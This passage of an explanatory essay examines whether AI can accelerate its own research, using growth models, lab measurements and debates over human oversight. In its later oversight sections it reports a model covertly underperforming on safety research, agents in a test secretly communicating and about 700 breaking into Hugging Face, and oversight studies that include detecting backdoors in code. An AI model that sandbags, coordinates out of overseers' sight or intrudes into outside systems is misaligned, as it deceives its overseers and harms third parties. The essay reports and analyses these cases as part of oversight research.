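In the simplest version, AI does all the research at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But the easy ideas go first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists write this as

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the algorithms, R is the number of researchers and k is a constant. λ is the parallel exponent. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find: each time A doubles, the growth that a given effort produces falls by a factor of 2^β. On a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to

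A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half months. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. Measurements of λ alone vary by more than 0.4, the difference between these two values of β.

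If the faster case continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They expect frictions to turn it into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity, but don't know when those frictions would start to matter.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a friction that economic models tend to leave out. Each round of the loop takes time, because a laboratory has to find a better method, train a model with it and put the model to work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the faster case above, the fortieth doubling would take less than two days, which is impossible if training a model takes three months.

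A milder kind of explosion could still happen. If each generation took three months but multiplied ability by 2, then by 3, then by 4 and so on, ability would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. It would rise about 360,000-fold in the first two years.

### The tasks that people still do

So far this assumes that AI does the whole job. While people still do part of it, Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much that part can hold up the rest. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as before,

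overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI did 90% of the work in a 100-day research project perfectly and instantly, the other ten days of work would remain, so the project would go at most ten times faster. If AI did its share ten times faster instead of instantly, the project would take 19 days, making it about five times faster. Automating 99% of the work would raise the limit from 10 to 100, so automating the last few tasks matters more than automating most of the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that the company's hardest tasks to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

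Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. That suits a computer program, which has to carry out the same steps however fast the machine is, but researchers can change their list. If a team used to spend a week deciding which of five ideas to program, and programming now takes almost no time, the team can skip that decision and program all five. The list can also get longer, since somebody may have to review the agents' code.

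Anthropic's figures on code show how hard it is to estimate the speedup of a whole job from the speedup of one task. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must then have more than doubled a researcher's total output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the Cobb–Douglas model, which is common in economics, total output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. An eightfold increase in code therefore doubles output if coding is a third of the job, since 8^(1/3) = 2, and raises it 2.8-fold if coding is half.

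Others at METR disagree with Kwa. The condition about the value of a line of code is doubtful, because agents can write far more code than a job needs, as Cursor's old swarm did. In another July note, METR (2026) also warns that reports of AI improving algorithms mostly cover successes, so they are hard to generalise from.

### Trammell's model of parallel research

Even full automation might leave a limit on the speed of progress that the formula for the loop leaves out. In that formula, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a factory where robots build robots. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find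 possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results, because a second copy of the same research paper adds almost nothing. Doubling everything in a factory, by contrast, at least doubles its output, because a second robot is as useful as the first.

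Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology. Anthropic's agent teams are one example. Another would be a simulation of the factory accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. In the model,

effective research = the smaller of (raw research inputs) and (what parallelisation technology can put to use)

Trammell thinks raw inputs, such as researchers and equipment, have usually been scarcer than the ability to organise them. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than anyone learns to organise them.

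This is a stricter limit than a constant λ below 1, under which each extra agent adds less than the last but always adds something. In Trammell's model, at any given moment, agents above a certain number add nothing. The same was true in Chai's simulation once agents outnumbered the steps ready to start.

What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. The rates in the table are illustrative and do not come from him. They are based on the assumption that each doubling of technology triples the raw research inputs and doubles the effective research needed to keep progress at a steady pace.

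| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of technology | Result | Time for the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | 3 times | The explosion that conventional models predict | 9 to 10 days |
| Faster than technology in general but slower than research inputs | 2.5 times | A slower explosion | 7 weeks |
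| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | 2 times | No lasting acceleration, though automation may have raised the growth rate | 1 year |

Trammell's model changes what forecasters can learn from history. They usually ask whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. If it has grown more slowly, both conventional models and Trammell's predict that research on fixed inputs won't explode. Faster growth implies an explosion in conventional models, but in Trammell's it is compatible with any of the three cases. To tell which case applies, forecasters also need to know how quickly people or AI can make research more parallel, which hardly anyone has studied.

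Trammell argues that no laboratory could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with ten trillion parameters, each of which could only be 0 or 1, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

So laboratories have to search, and Trammell sees two sources of delay. The first is the serial depth of experiments. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires advances such as faster chips. The second is coordination. A million artificial researchers need to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and spread out over the promising directions. Increasing the number who can do this at once is itself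 a research problem, subject to the same two delays.

Trammell doesn't conclude that an explosion is impossible, or even that it would be late. Copies share knowledge so easily that switching from human to artificial researchers might raise the ceiling a great deal, though only once. Automation could also help in ways that don't depend on the number of copies, since individual models may develop better research taste and developers may learn to make copies that think differently. Copies are now too alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

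Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same length of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The time is fixed because progress on a long project also slows as the remaining ideas get harder, and the experiment has to separate that slowdown from the effect of crowding. The results would probably overstate how well large groups of agents would do at AI research in general, since a small training run with a clear score is easier to divide and check than most AI research.

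People already compete to train NanoGPT quickly, and language models have contributed to some of the records. Yet METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change in the pace of those records, or of similar ones for CIFAR-10, an image-recognition task. The discovery of software vulnerabilities and new mathematics did speed up over the same period. METR calls the lack of a clear change in the records somewhat puzzling, because in January a research team reported that a simple model, at trivial cost, had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried.

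*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a comparison that may explain this. An agent that improves an algorithm is like a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. It quickly picks a lot of apples, but then people have to go back up the ladder. If this is right, each new model brings a burst of progress by making improvements the last one couldn't, and the long-run pace depends on how much further each new model can reach.

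### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research needs chips as well as researchers, and a laboratory can copy artificial researchers but not chips. If the number of artificial researchers grows while the supply of chips for experiments doesn't, progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for limited experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the two inputs can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

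A standard formula shows how much depends on this number. If compute (C) and thinking (T) have equal weight,

research output = (½ C^ρ + ½ T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where elasticity = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The table keeps compute fixed and increases only the thinking.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with a million times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
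| 0.8 | 5 times | 14 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2.6 | about 35 times | more than 300,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. Their baseline version counts all research compute equally. Laboratories bought much more compute per researcher as it became cheaper, which gives an elasticity of about 2.6.

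The other version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the best current models. These experiments have become much more expensive because the models have grown. If researchers could replace experiments, laboratories would have responded by running fewer of them per researcher, but they did not. In this version the elasticity is close to zero, so a million times as much thinking would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

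The data are patchy, partly guesswork, and cover only four companies. Better data on spending might not settle the question, because the two answers differ over what kind of experiments research requires. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from small models, the baseline is closer to the truth. Whitfill adds that the analysis starts when AI can fully replace a human researcher, and that substantial self-improvement might be possible before then.

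Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that limited compute would stop an explosion in its early stages. He argues, among other things, that economists estimate elasticities from modest changes in the mix of inputs, while an explosion would involve far more thinking per chip than anyone has observed. This is a good reason to distrust both the top and bottom rows of the table.

Davidson also points out that artificial researchers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. They could choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and get more from small models. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them each year. Some improvements need little compute, such as better tools or software around a model. GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from changing two settings is an example.

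These replies make an elasticity of zero hard to believe, but they don't show that it is above 1. An improvement that works in a small model can disappear in a large one, and then the laboratory still has to run the large experiment. Reducing the compute each experiment needs doesn't help much if the models worth experimenting on grow just as quickly.

### What OpenAI's researchers get from their agents

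By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth. For every day that a person worked, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

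The number of experiments per person running them reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But Naam points out how small the increase was compared with the increase in AI use. Tokens per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments grew only 1.6-fold. If the two are related by a power law, the exponent is

log 1.6 / log 124 ≈ 0.1

At that rate, using ten times as many tokens produces about 25% more experiments. Some of the increase may be due to OpenAI's supply of compute, which also grew significantly, rather than to agents.

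The comparison makes agents look weaker than they are, because they started from almost nothing. If their working time grew as fast as their tokens, they did 3.1 / 124 = 0.025 days of work for each human day before the increase. Counting people and agents together, the laboratory's labour then rose fourfold, from about 1.03 days to 4.1. Getting 1.6 times the experiments from four times the labour gives an exponent of about 0.34 instead of 0.1, though returns still diminish sharply. Counting experiments also leaves out any help the agents gave researchers in choosing better experiments or learning more from each one.

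People remain heavily involved in the agents' work. In the six months before the report, agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Amdahl's law would predict a modest overall speedup from this pattern, however many tokens the agents used.

Naam draws on evidence like this to estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 means that each improvement in AI causes another of the same size, his estimate puts the current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10% improvement then leads to a further 1% to 2%, followed by much smaller gains. In total, the feedback adds between 11% and 25% to the progress that would have happened without it. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly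 underestimated AI.

### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

Anthropic's estimate of automation is higher than OpenAI's planning figures would suggest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

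The share of the work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster the whole gets done. If Claude did 26% of a fixed list of tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times faster. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter.

METR tried to measure the results directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work at the company, including about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received free tokens for the analysis but no payment. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year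 and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI's help caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

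These figures imply a stronger loop than Naam's. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, then without AI's help the pace would have been 1.18. On the scale used above, the strength of the feedback is

1 − 1.18 / 1.9 ≈ 0.38

This is two to four times Naam's estimate but still well below 1. The calculation is rough because it treats the earlier period as free of AI help and ignores the delay between a better model and the discoveries it leads to. The outcome then depends on whether the strength is rising. Amdahl's law suggests that it could rise quickly as the last human tasks are automated, while Naam expects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to hold it down.

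There is a simpler explanation for some of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes, after METR's report, that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to coding agents, because they were still poor. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, so the company may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the benefit was only delayed, Anthropic's scores should rise faster than before but at a steady rate in 2027, whereas if AI is increasingly speeding up its own research, the rise should keep accelerating.

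The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning sign. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She adds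 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

In November, OpenAI published a different measure, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The company measured each model's loss on text from its own code that it had kept out of training. In the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

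Loss has an advantage over benchmarks, because a laboratory can't easily improve it by training for a particular test, but it misses a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the original scaling law, published his own company's curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, although reasoning made the later model far more capable. The loss curve therefore understates progress before 2026, which makes the change in February look larger.

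The curve also can't show what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped with the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas all at once, then used the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs. This explanation will look much weaker if the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027 without faster growth in compute, because the backlog would eventually run out. Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small.

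### One company, two accounts

Google DeepMind has given the most sceptical account of its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

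A month later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The company released stronger models in those weeks, so the situation may have changed, but both statements could also have been true at the same time.

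Suppose a laboratory's agents use 124 times as many tokens as before, and the laboratory gets as much work done as if it had quadrupled its staff. Much of that work is debugging and monitoring training runs. Limited by its chips, the laboratory runs only 1.6 times as many experiments, but it chooses them better and produces twice as much useful research as before. If improving the model has meanwhile become twice as hard, the model improves at the same rate as before. The capability index would show no speed-up, but AI would still be a major factor, because progress would have been half as fast without it. Naam lists the possibility that the whole industry needs better AI just to maintain its pace.

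If research at a second laboratory became three times as productive while the work became only one and a half times as hard, its models would improve twice as fast, as Anthropic's seem to have done. The counts of tokens, code and experiments could look much the same at both laboratories. Benchmarks and loss measure progress more directly, but they also improve with compute and human ideas, so they can't show how much AI contributed.

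To test whether automated AI research can speed itself up, a laboratory could give comparable teams the same chips and the same kind of research problem, let some use the newest agents, restrict the others to agents from a year ago, and compare what they discover. The difference would measure how much a year's progress in AI adds to AI research. If the laboratory repeated the trial with each new generation of agents, it would also learn whether the benefit was growing faster than the problems were getting harder.

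## Whether human oversight adds capability or limits it

People who oversee AI do three jobs. They direct the work by choosing problems and judging which approaches look promising. They check it for errors. They authorise it by using their right to approve a result or stop the work. In the payroll example, the payroll manager checks the work and the finance director authorises it.

If an AI system picks worse problems without people, or misses errors they would catch, then people add to what it can do, and a superintelligence built by the same methods might not be possible without them. The right to stop a system doesn't make it more capable, but people may need that right anyway because they have to live with the results.

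### Choosing what to work on

About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to an October 2026 figure from Google DeepMind. This is the broadest recent measure of how much people still do. It fits the finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI now does some parts of AI research but "humans remain involved". Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence that it can't yet. But the 88% figure counts setting the direction and fixing a line as the same kind of involvement. It also measures how often people took part, not how much worse the code would have been without them.

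The Navier–Stokes run shows how much a few human decisions might add. OpenAI's researchers moved agents onto the problem once the Euler result made it look promising. Suppose a swarm divides its agents equally among ten problems and can solve only one of them. Moving every agent onto that problem gives it ten times as many agents, which by Ord's estimate is equivalent to three to five times as much thinking. A person can make that decision in an afternoon, and it requires no extra chips.

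But the person has to pick the right problem. The same researchers took agents off the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved two months later. A planner agent might also have moved the swarm to Navier–Stokes, since the success with Euler was an obvious clue. People may keep an advantage in less obvious choices longer than in programming, because the results of research decisions arrive too slowly to train a model on many of them.

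A lasting advantage from human oversight would not rule out superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because a system could outperform large groups of experts and still do better with a good human research director.

Some decisions about what a swarm should do are not matters of skill. For example, whether it should spend its week on fluid flow or on malaria depends partly on what people want. Even if a system can predict the consequences of each choice very well, that doesn't settle who should choose.

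### When a reviewer makes the answer worse

Measuring what people add requires comparing people and AI together with AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 older experiments that did this across many tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually did better than both when people alone were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

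A competent reviewer can make an AI's answers less accurate. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its wrong answers but also overturns 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right more than about 92% of the time, the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix.

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 94.7% |

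The reviewer is equally good in every row. But as the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. When the AI alone scores above about 92%, adding the reviewer lowers the score. A company can avoid this by having the reviewer ask for a second look instead of overruling the AI. It could also use the reviewer only for the kinds of questions that people still answer better than the AI.

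The experiments in the meta-analysis are from 2020 to 2023, and most of the AI systems in them did a single narrow task. Most newer studies instead measure how much AI speeds people up. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the follow-up gave no reliable answer. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost the people AI helped most. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and they could not properly time developers who ran several agents at once.

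METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. It is a small version of the trial that would show whether each generation of agents adds more to AI research than the last. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, and it measures how much a better model helps people. Measuring what people contribute would require a comparison with the model working alone.

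The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study of AI agents optimising on their own, to which METR added a hypothetical curve for people and AI working together. If people made good decisions about when and how to use the AI, this curve should lie above the curves for people alone and AI alone. In the meta-analysis, people often failed to make such decisions when the AI was better than they were.

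### The queue for human review

Checking also takes time, and in software it now takes more time than writing. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, says her team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it after a change to the team's agent grew enormous. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased how much code developers wrote but not how much software firms shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French account of the same research, adds that review times rose by 49% and review requests nearly doubled.

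A firm that abolished human review would ship more software but also more faults, and counting what firms ship doesn't show which effect is larger. When people and agents work well together, the gains can be large even with review. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI writes three-quarters of Google's new code and human developers review it, and Google finished one complicated migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier.

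Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further in giving up the idea that a person should understand everything. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the program. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and few human reviewers would want to work at that pace.

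### Supervising something stronger than yourself

Reviewers have a harder problem when they could not judge the work even with unlimited time. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems stronger than the supervisor. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than coming up with it, so the judge can correctly decide questions it could not have answered alone. In another method, people check a model slightly stronger than themselves, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on.

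Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how success falls as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a contest between the supervisor and the system and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points below an opponent expects to score about one point in eleven. From the results of four games, they calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap:

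| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

These figures already allow for a chain of models of the best length, and success falls further when the gap is wider.

Adding links to a chain of supervision makes each check easier but creates more places to fail. Suppose checking is so much easier than doing that a supervisor performs as if rated 400 points higher. One direct check across a 400-point gap then succeeds half the time. With one model in the middle, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three models in the middle, each of the four checks succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the gap is 1,200 points, the best possible chain has six links and succeeds only 19% of the time,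 even with the same generous advantage.

This evidence is limited because the models in the games are old and each game sets the stronger system against the supervisor. A system that is trying to help should be easier to oversee. A mathematical proof checker is far weaker than the models whose proofs it checks, yet it works just as well when those models improve. The gap in ability matters most when the supervisor has to rely on judgement, for example to assess a research plan or a policy.

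Supervisors also can't assume that a system is doing its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. This is a problem for companies that hope AI will improve oversight, because someone who sees only the weak result may think the model can't do better.

### Following ten agents or approving a list

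Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people have already lost track of what AI agents are doing. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that a person can stay properly involved with perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that above this number no person or group could keep track of everything the agents do. He wants governments to outlaw large swarms.

He gives no measurement for the limit of ten, but calculations for large swarms support his view. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years, and would reveal none of the agents' thinking between messages. Hiring a thousand people to watch ten agents each wouldn't solve this, because they would also have to notice what happened between their groups. There are about 50 million possible pairs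 among 10,000 agents, compared with 45 among ten.

Davenport's main example is an OpenAI test of 1,200 agents that were meant to stay separate. The agents found a way to communicate through an unapproved message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An automatic alarm for any contact between agents might have caught this without anyone monitoring all 1,200. But someone would have had to think of that alarm beforehand, and designers won't have thought of every way a swarm can misbehave.

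*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) accepts that people can't read everything. It proposes that they instead review and approve a short list of decisions that a software project depends on but its code does not contain, such as why a program retries a failed payment only three times or which team owns a piece of data. Software would then check every change against the list. The proposal is meant for any agent whose work exceeds what its reviewers can verify, whether because the agent is clever or just because it is fast, so it doesn't assume a general superintelligence.

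Gholinejad supports the proposal with a simple model of changes that rely on outdated information and get past review:

escaping changes = r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρ × d)

Agents make r changes a day. Each change relies on k facts about the project, and each fact has a probability s of being out of date. People read a share ρ of the changes, and a reader catches a change affected by an out-of-date fact with probability d. The table uses the values in Gholinejad's illustration (k = 5, s = 5% and d = 80%) and assumes that people can read 100 changes a day. The last two columns show the results if fresher project records reduce s to 1%, or if an automatic check covers every change and catches 90% of the affected ones.

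| Changes a day | Affected changes that readers catch | Escapes with human reading alone | Escapes with fresher records | Escapes with an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 208 | 45 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 2,244 | 486 | 226 |

Not every escaping change is wrong, since an outdated fact may make no difference. The bottom row is still a good argument against relying on readers alone. But escapes keep growing in every column, because the remedies only slow their growth. To keep escapes from increasing, a project would have to limit its agents to the speed of its reviewers, which would waste much of what the agents can do.

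The list is useful only if it is accurate, and records go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and found that almost half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations no longer existed, depending on how one interprets the references. Gholinejad also cites an experiment in which such files did not generally help agents complete tasks and raised their costs by about a fifth.

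Gholinejad has built the proposal as a tool for Claude Code but reports no measured effect. In the first version, the agent reviews its own work against the list, so it may miss the same problems it missed while doing the work. The design also addresses Davenport's point only where work needs approval before it takes effect. A bad change to a payroll program can be held for approval, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not submitting changes for anyone to approve.

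### Who answers for the result

Gholinejad also argues that people should keep authority however capable agents become. A project decision balances costs, risks and obligations to others, and the project's owners have to answer for that balance. An agent may predict the consequences better than any engineer and still have no right to decide. Because this argument is about who should govern, improvements in AI do not refute it.

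Catalini and colleagues see an economic purpose in giving people the right to approve machines' work. They recommend a "sandwich" in which people say what they want, machines do the work, and people verify the result and underwrite it, meaning they accept liability if it turns out badly. A court can hold a finance director responsible for paying the wrong wages, but fining a swarm of AI agents would achieve little.

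Catalini and colleagues doubt that this arrangement is stable. They describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their own experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. A director who could once judge the program may end up signing whatever the agents deliver, which would leave the company with someone to blame but no real check on the program.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, so a model that obeys will by design complete fewer tasks than one that doesn't. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so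 nobody knows how much capability the models would lose.

### A waiting period for the next model

The largest step for humans to authorise is letting a new model help build its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing capability growth so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

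The length of the wait sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, the time one round of AI improving AI takes. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds a year, even if everything else took no time. A wait of 14 days would allow up to 26, which would hardly limit development while a round still takes months. A laboratory might avoid the longer wait by improving its models in many small steps, so a law would have to define "much stronger" carefully.

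Waiting to use a new model would delay ordinary progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model makes them 1.8 times as fast, as Fable 5 did in METR's pilot, a 75-day wait would delay research by about 33 days and a 14-day wait by about six.

Critics who want more caution consider Amodei's proposed slowdown far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei offers to slow to 85. Even if superintelligence were six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each generation would add only 84 days.

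Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, as he writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. America's lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the group's forecasters estimate this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

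David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that a company is asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The charge is most plausible for the paperwork and testing, which a rich laboratory can afford more easily than a new one. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would apply first to the company with the strongest model (Anthropic, in November) and could give its rivals time to catch up.

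### The case that oversight only slows things down

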